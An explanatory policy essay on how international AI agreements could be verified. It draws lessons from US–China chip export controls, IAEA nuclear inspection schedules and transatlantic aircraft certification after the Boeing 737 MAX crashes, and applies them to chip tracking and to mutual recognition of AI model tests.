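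Export controls slow China's laboratories and make American officials better at tracing chips, but they also make verification harder. A government that declares where its chips are gives its rival a list to compare with export records, so it has a reason not to declare them if its companies obtained any illegally, as American officials alleged in the DeepSeek dispute. The reward also loses value as China builds its own supply. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while developing domestic chips, though he thought them many years behind. If they are closer than he thinks, a separate supply chain will grow that no outside inspector has ever seen. Keeping export controls out of the safety talks probably made the hotline easier to agree, but talks on a verified compute limit would have to include them.

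### Nuclear safeguards

For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has persuaded rival states to accept inspections. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors more than 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals. Its staff face criminal penalties for leaking secrets. It also accepts intelligence from governments, which helped it investigate undeclared work in Iran and North Korea.

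The International Atomic Energy Agency bases how often it checks nuclear material on how long a state would need to turn it into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, and of the same materials in used reactor fuel within three months. For low-enriched or natural uranium, which would need much more processing, the goal is one year. An AI agreement could use the same principle, with frequent checks at sites that could train a frontier model in days and less frequent checks at small ones.

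Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if any is missing, but a model's weights fit on a few disks, and anyone with access can copy them and leave the original in place. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, which is why most verification proposals track them rather than the models. The nuclear record also supports the deterrence condition. Inspectors caught North Korea, but the penalty was too small to deter a government that wanted a bomb, and it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions.

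### Aircraft certificates before and after the 737 MAX

Under agreements such as the one between the United States and the European Union, an aviation authority reviewing a foreign aircraft accepts most of the other authority's findings instead of repeating every test. It concentrates its own review on agreed subjects, such as unusual design features. The two authorities work to similar standards and have examined each other's procedures, so each relies on those procedures as well as on the certificate.

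The failures in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX damaged that trust. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, while the American authority, which had issued the original certificate, waited until 13 March. The Americans cleared the repaired aircraft in November 2020. The European regulator cleared it in January 2021, after finishing its own review, which included test flights. China took until December 2021, and its airlines did not carry passengers on the aircraft again until 2023. The agreements remained in place, but each authority did more of the checking itself, and Europe began to examine new American designs more closely.

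AI institutes could adopt the same arrangement. Before Britain accepted an American certificate for a model, its institute would ask how the American testers elicit abilities, who pays them and whether they can refuse a developer. It would repeat a few of the most important tests, ask to be told of any change to the model, and keep the right to withdraw its acceptance without permission. The joint tests of 2024 were a start on checking the testers and repeating their tests. If the American institute could not share its classified tests, Britain would have to decide how much of the result to take on trust.

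Mutual recognition is easier in aviation than it would be between AI rivals, because no government wants the aircraft it certifies to crash, whereas a government may want its own models to be dangerous to an enemy. Rivals could still recognise each other's certificates for harms that both want to avoid, such as a public model that helps terrorists make a virus, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is a sensible place to begin. If a state might gain from breaking a limit, its certificate will not convince other governments unless they can inspect the chips themselves.
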